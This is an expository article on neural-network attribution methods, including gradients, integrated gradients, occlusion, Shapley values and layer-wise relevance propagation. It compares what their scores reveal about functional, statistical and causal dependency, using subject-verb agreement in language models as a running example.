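# Attribution methods for neural networks and what they reveal about dependencies

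## What an attribution score is and what "dependency" can mean

An attribution method gives each input of a neural network a number, its attribution score, for its part in one output of the network. People use the scores to check how a network arrives at its outputs, and sometimes to learn about what the training data describe. Suppose a language model, which predicts the next word of a text, is given "The keys to the cabinet" and assigns "are" a higher probability than "is". Which of the five words should get the high score?

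In English grammar, "are" depends on "keys". Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, explain that the form of a present-tense verb depends on the head noun of its subject, and that other nouns in between are irrelevant. "Cabinet" is what they call an agreement attractor, an intervening noun that differs in number from the subject. But an attribution score is supposed to describe the network, which may not follow this rule. A high score on "keys" would show, at most, that this network's preference for "are" rested on that word in this sentence. Whether it would also show something about English, or about causes, depends on what "dependency" means.

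### From a network to a score per word

Attribution methods treat a network as a function $f$ that takes a list of numbers $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ and returns a number. Each layer of the network multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results and applies a simple non-linear function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit the examples. A language model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every word in its vocabulary, then turns the logits into probabilities.

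*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines an attribution as a list $(a_1, \dots, a_n)$ in which $a_i$ is the contribution of input $x_i$ to the output, relative to a baseline. The baseline is a reference input that represents missing information, such as a black image or, for text, a vector of zeros. The definition doesn't specify how to measure a contribution, and each method does so differently. Many start from the gradient, the list of rates at which the output changes when one input changes slightly and the others stay fixed. The gradient of $f = 3x_1 - 2x_2$ is $(3, -2)$ everywhere, but a network's gradient varies from input to input. The choice of method matters a good deal in practice. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between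 two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

The user also has to choose which number to explain. The logit of "are" alone is a poor choice for the example, since it may be high just because "are" is a common word. *Attribution Analysis of Grammatical Dependencies in LSTMs* (Hao, 2020) instead explains the difference $y_{\text{are}} - y_{\text{is}}$. This difference equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two words' probabilities, so anything that raises both logits equally cancels.

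Words enter the network as vectors. In the language model that Hao examined, each word is a list of 650 numbers, so the five words before the verb make 3,250 inputs and an attribution method returns 3,250 scores. Nobody wants to look at those. The usual step is to add up the scores of a vector's entries:

$$R_t = \sum_i R_{t,i}$$

Here $R_{t,i}$ is the score of entry $i$ of the token at position $t$, where a token is one unit of the sequence (a word, part of a word, or a measurement). The main advantage of summing is that if the entry scores add up to the output, the token scores do too. However, positive and negative scores can cancel. A token whose entries score +2.0 and −1.9 gets a total of 0.1, the same as a token that hardly mattered.

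### Signed scores, absolute scores and averages

The sign of a score shows the direction of a word's influence. With $y_{\text{are}} - y_{\text{is}}$ as the output, a positive score means that the word pushed toward "are" and a negative score means that it pushed toward "is". Suppose "keys" gets +2.0 and "cabinet" gets −0.8. These scores are consistent with a network in which the attractor, "cabinet", favoured the wrong verb but "keys" outweighed it. By absolute value, "cabinet" is the second most important word, but this ranking doesn't show that it favoured "is". Absolute values are therefore suitable for finding which words mattered, but signed values are needed to find which words favoured a particular output.

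Each of these scores applies to one sentence. To describe a network in general, people average the scores over a dataset, but positive and negative scores can cancel. If a noun adds 1 to $y_{\text{are}} - y_{\text{is}}$ when it is plural and subtracts 1 when it is singular, its average score over a balanced dataset is zero, even though it changed the output every time. Averaging absolute values avoids this. So does subtracting the wrong form's logit from the right form's in every sentence, so that the sign shows whether the noun helped or hindered the right prediction. Hao aggregates scores over sentences built from fixed templates and sums the scores of all words that fill one slot, so that "in front of" gets a single score as a preposition. This allows comparisons between sentences of different lengths without hand-picked examples.

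An average of local scores differs from what statisticians usually call feature importance. Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, study measures of how much worse a model's predictions become when the user scrambles or removes an input. Calculating those measures requires the true answers, whereas an attribution score requires only the network's output, so users can calculate it in the same way even when the network is confidently wrong.

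### How an early word reaches a late position

"Keys" is the second word and the model predicts the verb after the fifth, so something has to carry the plural forward. A long short-term memory network (LSTM), the best-known recurrent network, processes one token at a time and keeps a memory vector, the cell state $c$. Hao (2020), in *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, writes the update as

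$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies vectors entry by entry, $g_t$ is new content and $h_t$ is the state that the network passes on. The forget, input and output gates $f_t$, $i_t$ and $o_t$ hold numbers between 0 and 1, which the network computes from the current token and the previous $h$. What "keys" adds to the cell state passes through three more forget gates, at "to", "the" and "cabinet". If each gate is 0.9, about 73% survives; after 100 such steps, less than 0.003% would. There is a second route too, because $h$ feeds into the gates and the new content of the next step.

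In each layer of a transformer, every position takes a weighted average of vectors from itself and the positions before it. The network computes these weights, called attention weights, afresh for each text. The position of "cabinet" can therefore draw on "keys" in one step, without a running memory, however many words separate them, up to the longest text the model can take. Because transformers stack many layers, information about "keys" can also move first to "to" or "the" and then to later positions.

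A state space model again uses a running memory, but each update is linear in that memory: $s_t = A_t s_{t-1} + B_t x_t$, with output $C_t s_t$. Unrolling the update shows an early token $x_j$'s path to the output as the term $C_t A_t A_{t-1} \cdots A_{j+1} B_j x_j$. The matrices are the same at every step in older designs, but in selective ones, the best known being Mamba, they depend on the current token, so the network can keep some tokens and drop others. A token then also affects the output by changing the matrices, which the unrolled term alone does not show.

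### Three meanings of dependency

*Functional dependence* is a property of the network. The output depends on $x_i$ if changing $x_i$ changes the output for at least some fixed values of the other inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues require that a variable's score be zero if the function does not depend on it.

*Statistical dependence* is a property of the data and has two forms. An input is marginally dependent on the target if knowing that input alone helps to predict the target. It is conditionally dependent if it still helps once certain other inputs are known. Ewald and colleagues show with two small examples that neither form implies the other. In the first, let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be independent fair coin flips and let $y$ be 1 exactly when they differ. Neither coin alone helps to predict $y$, but together they determine it. In the second, let $y = x_1$ and let $x_2$ be a slightly noisy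 copy of $x_1$. Then $x_2$ predicts $y$ well on its own but adds nothing once $x_1$ is known.

Ewald and colleagues also give the example of a doctor with several biomarkers, who may want to know which of them are associated with a disease, whether the best possible prediction needs a particular one, or whether a given set of others could replace it. They say that no single importance score can answer more than one of these questions. *xplainfi* (2026), which presents a software package for such scores, describes them as measures of a model's predictive reliance on an input under one particular way of disturbing it, rather than general measures of statistical dependence.

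*Causal dependence* concerns what would happen if someone set a variable to a new value. A direct cause enters the mechanism that produces the effect, while an indirect cause acts only through other variables. *Direct and Indirect Effects* distinguishes the total effect from the controlled direct effect. The total effect is the expected change in $y$ when someone changes $x$ and lets everything downstream respond. The controlled direct effect is the expected change when they also hold the intermediate variable fixed. The paper's example is a contraceptive pill suspected of raising the risk of thrombosis directly while lowering it by preventing pregnancy, which also raises the risk. The direct and indirect effects could nearly cancel, leaving a total effect near zero even though the pill directly raises the risk.

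### A chain in which the answers differ

Take a chain in which $x_1$ influences $x_2$ and $x_2$ influences $y$. Let $x_1$ have mean 0 and variance 1, let $x_2$ be $x_1$ plus independent noise with standard deviation 0.1, and let $y$ be $3x_2$ plus independent noise with variance 1. Does $y$ depend on $x_1$?

| Question about $x_1$ | Answer |
|---|---|
| Does it predict $y$ on its own? (marginal) | Yes, $y$ rises by 3 per unit on average |
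| Does it add anything given $x_2$? (conditional) | No |
| Would setting it to a new value change $y$? (total effect) | Yes, by 3 per unit |
| Would it do so with $x_2$ held fixed? (direct cause) | No |
| Does the network's output change with it? (functional) | That depends on the network |

For the last row, a network that computes $3x_2$ has an expected squared error of 1, the best possible, and does not depend on $x_1$. A network that computes $1.5x_1 + 1.5x_2$ has an error of 1.0225 and depends on both inputs equally. The two are hard to tell apart on a modest dataset. With 100 observations, even ordinary linear regression estimates the weight on $x_1$, whose true value is zero, with a standard error of about 1. A correct attribution score for $x_1$ could therefore be zero or half the total, depending on which function training reached, even though the chain is the same in both cases.

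Some papers on attribution treat the missing indirect effect as a defect of the scores. Much of their criticism concerns Shapley values, which average an input's effect on the output over all the orders in which one could switch the inputs from baseline to actual value. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) finds that, in linear models, the indirect effect vanishes in the standard version, which treats the inputs as independent. In an example from *Shapley Flow* (Wang, Wiens and Lundberg, 2020), a model predicts whether a pavement is slippery from the season, rain, a sprinkler and whether the pavement is wet, but its formula uses only the last two. Methods that ignore the causal links among the inputs give the season a score of zero. Wang and colleagues object that this could mislead a user, since a change of season would change the outcome. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using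 Edge Intervention* (2026) raises the same objection for an input that acts both directly and through a second input.

The zero correctly describes the formula and misleads only someone who wanted the total effect. Wang and colleagues point out a problem with the repair: one causal variant gives all the credit to the season and none to the sprinkler or the wet pavement, the only variables the formula uses. Their own method scores the links between variables instead of the variables, but it needs the causal graph as an input, so it can't help someone who hopes to infer that graph from a forecasting model's scores. Sarpong and Commey make the broader point that most attribution methods compute associations relative to some reference distribution, and that these become causal only under assumptions about how the data arose, which authors seldom state.

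### Grammar as a known answer, and faithfulness

In most applications, nobody knows the right dependencies beforehand, but grammar is an exception. In "the keys to the cabinet are", the verb must agree with "keys", so it has to change if "keys" becomes "key" but not if "cabinet" becomes "cabinets". If a network has learned this rule, the difference between its outputs for the two verbs, $y_{\text{are}} - y_{\text{is}}$, should show the same pattern. Anyone with access to the network can test this by making the two substitutions.

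A network could get most sentences right without following the rule. The noun nearest the verb is usually its subject, so that noun's number predicts the verb's form well, and Linzen and colleagues estimate that the sequence of nouns alone is enough to determine the form in about 95% of cases. Sentences with an attractor, such as the one about the keys, show whether a network follows the rule or relies on these statistics.

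Suppose a method gives its highest score to "cabinet". The network may have relied on "cabinet" and predicted "are" for some odd reason, in which case the score is right and the fault is in the network. Or the network may have used "keys" and the score is wrong, but the heatmap would look the same. A high score on "keys" is just as ambiguous, since a bad method can give the right word a high score while the network relies on something else.

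Faithfulness is the agreement between the scores and what the model actually computes. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. They imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a plausible explanation that does not reflect the model. Such an explanation may be worse than none.

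Jacovi and Goldberg found no agreed formal definition of faithfulness, only tests that rest on three assumptions: that models making the same predictions reason in the same way, that a model reasons similarly on similar inputs, and that the parts of an input contribute independently. They do not endorse the third, and the coin-flip example above violates it. They also expect every method to fail in some cases, because explanations simplify, so they call for measuring how faithful a method is on particular tasks or inputs instead of labeling it faithful or unfaithful. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as something researchers assess through proxies, each with its own assumptions.

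Jacovi and Goldberg reject tests that count how often a method gives a word such as "keys" the top score, because a human label records what the model ought to use, and a good method must also explain the model's mistakes. In work on agreement, for example, Poerner and colleagues assumed that the network relies on the subject and graded attribution methods by whether they marked it. Hao instead trusted one method's scores and used them to judge whether a network matches verbs with their subjects or is a "Clever Hans" predictor, one that gets by on accidental correlations. Each approach relies on an assumption that the other tests. In the white-box study, Hao avoids this circularity by setting an LSTM's weights by hand, so that the inputs that matter are known before anyone computes a score.

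## Scores from gradients and from removing inputs

Suppose we want to score how much "keys" in "The keys to the cabinet" contributes to the output $y_{\text{are}} - y_{\text{is}}$. We could change the word's vector slightly and measure how the output changes, or we could remove the word and run the network again. Most of the common methods build on one of these approaches, which can lead to opposite conclusions about the same word.

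### The gradient, alone and times the input

Saliency is the gradient with its sign removed. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, start from linear functions, whose weights show how much each input matters. A deep network isn't linear, but very close to a given input $x$ it behaves almost as if it were, and the weights of that local approximation are the gradient. The score is

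$$a_i = \left|\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

Computing the gradient takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, and gives the scores of all inputs at once. The backward pass uses backpropagation, the procedure that finds gradients during training, and carries it all the way to the inputs. Simonyan and colleagues used the scores to locate objects in photographs with a network that had learned only from image labels. Their error was 46.4% in a contest whose winner, which had learned from object locations, had an error of 29.9%.

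However, the gradient doesn't reflect the size of an input: in $3x_1 - 2x_2$, $x_1$ gets a score of 3 whether its value is 0 or 100. Gradient times input takes the size into account:

$$a_i = x_i \, \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

In a linear function without a constant term, the products of each input and its gradient add up to the output. In other functions, *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) calls each product a first-order approximation of the effect of setting that input to zero. The multiplication adds almost no computation.

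As a side effect, an input of zero always gets a score of zero. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, imagine a classifier that correctly recognises a black ball on a white background. If black is encoded as 0, the ball can never show up in the scores. The scores can also change abruptly. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, consider a unit that computes $\text{ReLU}(x - 10)$, where ReLU, the rectified linear unit, replaces negative values with zero. As $x$ passes 10, the score jumps from 0 to slightly more than 10, although the output is still close to zero.

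### Averaging many gradients

Gradients are also erratic. Smilkov and colleagues shifted an image by an amount too small for a person to notice, and the partial derivatives for a single pixel changed sharply along the way, even though the network kept classifying the image correctly. Their remedy, SmoothGrad, adds random noise to the input $n$ times and averages the gradients:

$$a_i = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{\partial f(x + \epsilon_k)}{\partial x_i}, \qquad \epsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

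In the SmoothGrad experiments, a noise level of 10–20% of the range of pixel values worked well, and the maps changed little beyond 50 samples. With 50 samples, SmoothGrad takes about fifty times as much computation as saliency. The researchers judged the maps by looking at 200 images because they had no correct answers to compare them with. Their judgments are evidence that the maps are plausible, but provide little evidence about whether the maps are faithful.

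Integrated gradients average along a straight line instead of in a cloud around the input. The line runs from a baseline $x'$ to the input $x$, and Sundararajan and colleagues define the score as

$$a_i = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha (x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha$$

In practice, one computes the gradient at $m$ evenly spaced points on the line, averages the results, and multiplies by $x_i - x_i'$. This takes one forward and one backward pass per point, however many inputs there are. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points are usually enough to get within 5% of the integral, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a highly non-linear translation system built from LSTMs. For $\text{ReLU}(x - 10)$ and a baseline of 0, the gradient is 0 until the path reaches 10 and 1 after that. An input of 10.1 therefore gets a score of 0.1, which equals the output.

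### Replacing inputs and running the network again

Occlusion needs no gradients. One replaces an input with its baseline value, runs the network again and records how far the output falls:

$$a_i = f(x) - f(x \text{ with } x_i \text{ replaced by } x_i')$$

Removing inputs became popular through *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), which covers parts of an image and records the classifier's output. The score is a measured change, not an approximation, but it takes $n + 1$ forward passes for $n$ inputs. Ancona, Ceolini and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, mention that this can take up to hours for a single image. They also show that the result depends heavily on how much of the image is covered at a time. In their example, the scores concentrate on the main subject of the image only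 when the patches are large.

Shapley values deal with this by covering every possible set of inputs. If $v(S)$ is the output when only the inputs in the set $S$ are present, the Shapley value of input $i$ is

$$a_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|! \, (n - |S| - 1)!}{n!} \bigl[ v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \bigr]$$

The fraction is the share of all input orderings in which exactly the inputs in $S$ come before input $i$. Five words have 32 subsets and twenty words have over a million, so exact calculation is infeasible for most texts.

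Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, which defines $v(S)$ as the expected output given the values of the inputs in $S$. Their approximation for arbitrary models, Kernel SHAP, switches inputs on and off in many combinations, records the output for each, and fits a linear regression with one coefficient per input. They prove that the coefficients are the Shapley values if each combination has the weight

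$$\frac{n - 1}{\binom{n}{|S|} \, |S| \, (n - |S|)}$$

and the regression covers all combinations. With a sample, they are estimates.

The expected output given only some of the inputs is hard to calculate, so Lundberg and Lee suggest assuming that the inputs are independent, which amounts to filling in missing inputs from random training examples. This can change the scores. Suppose, as in the earlier chain, that $x_2$ is $x_1$ plus a little noise, and that a network computes $3x_2$ for the input $x_1 = x_2 = 1$. The expected output given only $x_1 = 1$ is already 3, so both inputs get 1.5 under the original definition. Under the independence assumption, $x_1$ gets 0 and $x_2$ gets 3. The 1.5 for $x_1$ reflects a statistical dependence in the data, while the 0 correctly reflects that the network ignores $x_1$. But computing that 0 requires running the network on pairs such as $x_1 = 1$ and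 $x_2 = -1$, which practically never occur.

### Two inputs, either of which is enough

Shrikumar and colleagues use a tiny network to show how gradients and occlusion can both miss an input. It computes

$$f = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - x_2)$$

The output is 0 at $(0,0)$ and 1 at $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$, so either input alone is enough to produce the full output. How much did each input contribute to the output at $(1,1)$?

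There, $1 - x_1 - x_2$ is $-1$, so the ReLU returns 0 and still does after any small change to the inputs. The gradient is therefore $(0, 0)$, and so is gradient times input. SmoothGrad hardly helps, because even with 20% noise, only about one sample in 5,000 lands where the gradient isn't zero. Occlusion with a baseline of 0 also gives both inputs a score of zero, because setting either one to 0 leaves the other unchanged, which is enough to keep the output at 1.

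Integrated gradients follows the straight line from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$. When both inputs equal $\alpha$, the function is $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - 2\alpha)$. The gradient for each input is 1 until $\alpha = 0.5$ and 0 afterwards, so it averages 0.5 and each input scores 0.5. Shapley values with the same baseline give the same scores, because they average over the two orders in which the inputs can be added, and each input raises the output by 1 if added first and by 0 if added second.

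The output functionally depends on both inputs, since changing $x_1$ from 0 to 1 changes the output when $x_2 = 0$. The zeros therefore don't mean that the network ignores the inputs. The zero gradients correctly show that small changes to the inputs don't affect the output at this point, and the zero occlusion scores correctly show that removing either input has no effect while the other is present. Language often has such redundancy. In "These keys to the cabinet", both "These" and "keys" mark the plural, so if a network can use either one, occluding each word separately would give both a score of zero.

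A score of 0.5 shows that both inputs matter, but not how. For example, it doesn't distinguish $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$, which needs both inputs because it is 1 at $(1,1)$ and 0 at the other three corners, from $(x_1 + x_2)/2$, which adds half of each input.

| Score of each input at (1, 1), baseline (0, 0) | Either is enough | Both are needed | The inputs add up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
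| Gradient times input | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Occlusion | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shapley values | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Integrated gradients and Shapley values give the same scores for all three networks, whereas occlusion gives different ones. If an input has a high integrated-gradients score and an occlusion score near zero, redundancy is a likely reason, and removing the suspected pair together tests this directly. In the network where either input is enough, removing both lowers the output from 1 to 0.

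### Completeness and implementation invariance

With $n$ inputs, there are $n$ unknown scores and only one output to divide among them, so infinitely many answers are possible. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* that researchers therefore narrow the choice by requiring certain properties, but that these properties may not be enough to make an explanation meaningful.

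Completeness means that the scores account for the whole difference between the input and the baseline:

$$\sum_i a_i = f(x) - f(x')$$

Integrated gradients satisfy this for any baseline. Shapley values do too, with $v(\emptyset)$, the output when no input is present, in place of $f(x')$. Occlusion doesn't satisfy it. In the table, its scores add up to 0 in one case and 2 in another, although the difference to explain is 1 in both. Gradient times input is complete for linear functions without a constant term and for ReLU networks without biases, but not in general. Saliency and SmoothGrad aren't designed to be complete.

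Completeness also lets us check whether integrated gradients has used enough steps. With 20 steps at $\alpha = 0.05, 0.10, \dots, 1$, the two-input example gives each input a score of 0.45, so the total is 10% short. With 100 steps, it is 2% short. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend comparing the sum with $f(x) - f(x')$ every time and adding steps if they differ.

Implementation invariance means that two networks with the same output for every input get the same scores, however different their layers and weights are. All the methods so far satisfy it, because they use only outputs and gradients, and both belong to the function. It isn't trivial, though. Sundararajan and colleagues give this pair:

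$$\text{ReLU}\bigl(\text{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \text{ReLU}(x_2)\bigr) \quad \text{and} \quad \text{ReLU}\bigl(\text{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \text{ReLU}(x_2)\bigr)$$

The two networks always give the same output. At $(3, 1)$, with a baseline of zero, integrated gradients give scores of 1.5 and −0.5 for both. DeepLIFT, introduced by Shrikumar and colleagues, passes differences from the baseline back through the layers. It gives 1.5 and −0.5 for one network but 2 and −1 for the other. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) repeats the claim that DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation fail the requirement that networks with identical outputs get identical scores. Whether layer-wise relevance propagation fails must depend on the rule used, since Ancona and colleagues prove that in ReLU networks one rule equals gradient times input, which meets the requirement.

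These properties don't single out one method. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at $(1, 3)$ with a baseline of zero, integrated gradients give everything to $x_1$, because it is the smaller input along the whole line from the baseline. Shapley values give 0.5 to each input, because the output stays at zero until both are present. Sundararajan and colleagues, who invented integrated gradients, admit that preferring one result over the other is somewhat subjective. They object to Shapley values mostly on practical grounds: adding the inputs in even one random order takes $n$ runs of the network, and the partly replaced inputs may not resemble anything in the training data.

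### What stands for a missing word or measurement

An input that equals its baseline always scores zero in integrated gradients and occlusion, because nothing changes. The choice of baseline therefore determines what the scores can show. Shrikumar and colleagues advise users to ask what they want to measure differences against. With "The key to the cabinet" as the baseline for "The keys to the cabinet", only "keys" can get a nonzero score, and that score is the whole effect of the plural. This baseline works well for testing agreement, but it cannot show which word the network relies on.

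For that purpose, the baseline has to represent the absence of every word. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that their vectors of zeros don't correspond to any valid text, but argue that training tends to leave unimportant words with short vectors, so zero is a natural limit. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) disagrees for models that predict the next word, arguing that zeros and padding tokens, which fill up short texts, are off-distribution inputs that such a model never learned to treat as missing information. The paper's own model is a diffusion language model, which learns by filling in masked positions, so it has learned to treat its mask token as missing information.

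Another common requirement is that the output at the baseline be near zero, so that the scores divide up the output itself. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) compares inputs made up only of mask tokens with inputs made up only of padding tokens. At a length of 100, the output is 0.07 for masks and 1.12 for padding. At a length of 1, the values are 1.36 and 1.40, so neither baseline is near zero for very short texts. A near-zero output also doesn't guarantee that a baseline is neutral. Someone could alter a photograph of a microscope until the output for "elephant" is zero, but Sundararajan and colleagues warn that the attribution scores would then partly reflect features of that baseline.

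In time series, zero is often a meaningful value. It may represent a dry day, a temperature at the freezing point or, after standardization, an average measurement. A dry day can be the reason for a forecast of low river flow, but with a baseline of zero, its attribution score would be zero.

One remedy is to average over many realistic baselines. The scores then add up to $f(x)$ minus the mean output over the baselines, as *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) shows. For DNA, Shrikumar and colleagues shuffle the original sequence several times, which keeps its letters but destroys their order. *XU-RS* (2026), which attributes a measure of a language model's uncertainty to the words of a question, uses 256 training prompts as baselines for one model and three collections of 1,024 for another. When timing matters, realistic baselines also need to be aligned with the input, as *Shift-Invariant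 Feature Attribution in the Application of Wireless Electrocardiograms* (2026) points out. If the peak of a baseline heartbeat comes slightly earlier than the peak in the recording, subtracting one beat from the other produces large differences at both moments, even if the beats have the same shape.

### Paths designed for sequences

Integrated gradients also depend on the points between the baseline and the input. For a time series with a baseline of zero, every point on the straight line between them is the same series at a smaller scale. A heartbeat at half its height still has the same rhythm, so *TIMING* (2025) argues that the gradients don't capture the effect of losing the temporal pattern. The paper instead uses baselines in which some segments are zero and the rest keep their actual values. It masks whole segments rather than scattered points because neighbouring measurements carry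 meaning together. Masking segments breaks up the pattern, but a stretch of zeros in the middle of a recording may itself be off-distribution.

In text, the points on the line are mixtures of word vectors and mask or zero vectors, and most of them don't correspond to any word. Discretized integrated gradients, which *One Mind, Many Tongues* (2024) attributes to Sanyal and colleagues, follow a bent path through the space of word vectors instead. According to *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025), the reason is that word vectors form a discrete set, which points on a straight line represent poorly.

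Enguehard (2023), in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, objects that the ordinary path changes all words at once and can pass through sentences with a different meaning or none. His method moves one word at a time from the mask token to its actual vector while the other words stay fixed. He reports that it works very well on various models and datasets. Because only one word moves, the scores of its vector's entries add up to the word's occlusion score, which is the difference between the output for the full sentence and the output with that word masked. In the example with two sufficient inputs, $x_1$ would move from 0 to 1 while $x_2$ stays at 1, so the gradient would be zero throughout, and both inputs would again score zero.

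## Passing relevance backward through layers

Unlike the gradient and occlusion methods, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) takes an output value, such as a logit, and divides it among the neurons of the layer below. It then divides each neuron's portion among that neuron's inputs, and continues until the whole amount has reached the inputs of the network. Bach, Binder and colleagues, who called these portions relevance, introduced the method for image classifiers in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2015).

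### The basic rule

A neuron $k$ adds up contributions from the layer below. If neuron $j$ in that layer has the value $h_j$ and the connection has the weight $w_{jk}$, the contribution is $z_{jk} = h_j w_{jk}$. The total is $z_k = \sum_j z_{jk} + b_k$, where $b_k$ is a constant called the bias, and the neuron applies its non-linear function to this total. On the way back, the basic rule divides the neuron's relevance $R_k$ in proportion to the contributions:

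$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{z_{jk}}{z_k} R_k$$

The sum is needed because neuron $j$ usually feeds several neurons and collects a share from each.

Take a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and no biases, and give it the input $x = (1, 2)$:

$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) = 3, \qquad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(-x_1 + x_2) = 1, \qquad y = 2h_1 - h_2 = 5$$

The output starts with a relevance of 5. $h_1$ contributed 6 and $h_2$ contributed −1, so these are their relevances. The inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ contributed 1 and 2 to $h_1$, so $x_1$ gets a third of its relevance, which is 2, and $x_2$ gets two thirds, which is 4. They contributed −1 and 2 to $h_2$, which total 1, so their shares are also −1 and 2. Multiplying these shares by the relevance of $h_2$, −1, gives 1 for $x_1$ and −2 for $x_2$. Adding the relevance from $h_1$ and $h_2$ gives 3 for $x_1$ and 2 for $x_2$.

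Although $x_1$ is the smaller input, it scores higher because it increases the output through both neurons. It raises $h_1$ and lowers $h_2$, whose contribution to the output is negative. $x_2$ raises both neurons, so part of its effect cancels.

The relevance totals 5 at every stage, with 5 at the output, 6 − 1 in the hidden layer and 3 + 2 at the inputs. This property is called conservation, and Bach and colleagues make it the defining constraint of LRP. Each neuron's relevance must equal the sum of the shares it passes to its inputs. The input scores therefore add up to the output, so LRP satisfies completeness.

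### Where relevance goes missing

When neuron $k$ has a bias, the basic rule gives its inputs a total relevance of $R_k(1 - b_k/z_k)$, and the rest goes to the bias. The bias's share can be much larger in magnitude than the neuron's output. For example, the neuron $\text{ReLU}(x - 10)$ from the discussion of gradient times input outputs 0.1 at $x = 10.1$, which the rule divides into 10.1 for $x$ and −10 for the bias.

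A bias can also absorb all the relevance. In $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - x_2)$ at $(1, 1)$, either input alone is enough to make the output 1. The ReLU returns 0, so the constant 1 at the output takes all the relevance and both inputs score zero, as they do with gradients. Conservation holds if one counts the bias, but the scores don't show that the output depends on the inputs.

Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, point out that token scores add up exactly to the logit only if all biases are zero. They recommend setting the biases to zero to check whether an implementation of LRP is correct. Bach and colleagues mention the alternative of redistributing the bias's share among the neuron's inputs.

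The basic rule has a numerical problem too. If a neuron receives 100 and −99.9, its total is 0.1, and the two shares are 1,000 and −999 times its relevance. The epsilon rule adds a small constant to the denominator, with the same sign as the total:

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{z_{jk}}{z_k + \epsilon \, \text{sign}(z_k)} R_k$$

This limits the shares of neurons whose inputs nearly cancel, but it loses some relevance. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) uses $\epsilon = 0.1$ and calls it relatively large. In the two-input network, this value gives scores of 2.79 and 2.01, which loses about 0.2 of the output. With $\epsilon = 1$, each input gets 1.67 and a third of the output is lost. Samek, Arras and colleagues, in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, regard a moderate loss as useful because it removes weak or contradictory contributions that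 would otherwise make the scores noisy.

### When the basic rule equals gradient times input

Gradient times input gives the same scores as the basic rule, 3 and 2. Near $(1, 2)$ both hidden neurons are active, so the network computes $2(x_1 + x_2) - (-x_1 + x_2) = 3x_1 + x_2$. The gradient is $(3, 1)$, and multiplying it by the inputs gives $(3, 2)$.

To see why this happens in every ReLU network without biases, suppose that the relevance of each neuron in some layer equals its value times the gradient of the output with respect to it, $R_k = h_k \, \partial y / \partial h_k$. This is true at the output, where the gradient is 1. An active ReLU returns its total unchanged, so $h_k = z_k$ and the division cancels:

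$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{h_j w_{jk}}{z_k} \, h_k \frac{\partial y}{\partial h_k} = h_j \sum_k w_{jk} \frac{\partial y}{\partial h_k} = h_j \frac{\partial y}{\partial h_j}$$

The sums run over the active neurons. An inactive neuron has a value of zero, so it has no relevance to pass on, and it also blocks the gradient. The same relation therefore holds one layer down and, by repeating the argument, at the inputs.

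The equality holds with biases as long as they stay in the denominator $z_k$. Redistributing the bias's share breaks it. For example, in $\text{ReLU}(x - 10)$ at $x = 10.1$, $x$ would then get 0.1 instead of 10.1. A noticeable $\epsilon$ also breaks the equality.

LRP departs further from gradient times input when a network uses non-linear functions other than ReLU. Ancona and colleagues show that LRP with a negligible $\epsilon$ is the same as gradient times input, except that the backward pass uses the ratio $f(z)/z$ instead of the slope of each non-linear function $f$ at $z$. The ratio and the slope are equal for ReLU. For tanh at $z = 2$, the slope is 0.07 and the ratio is 0.48, so LRP passes back almost seven times as much. This can be an advantage, because the neuron's output has nearly levelled off there and the slope understates how much the input contributed.

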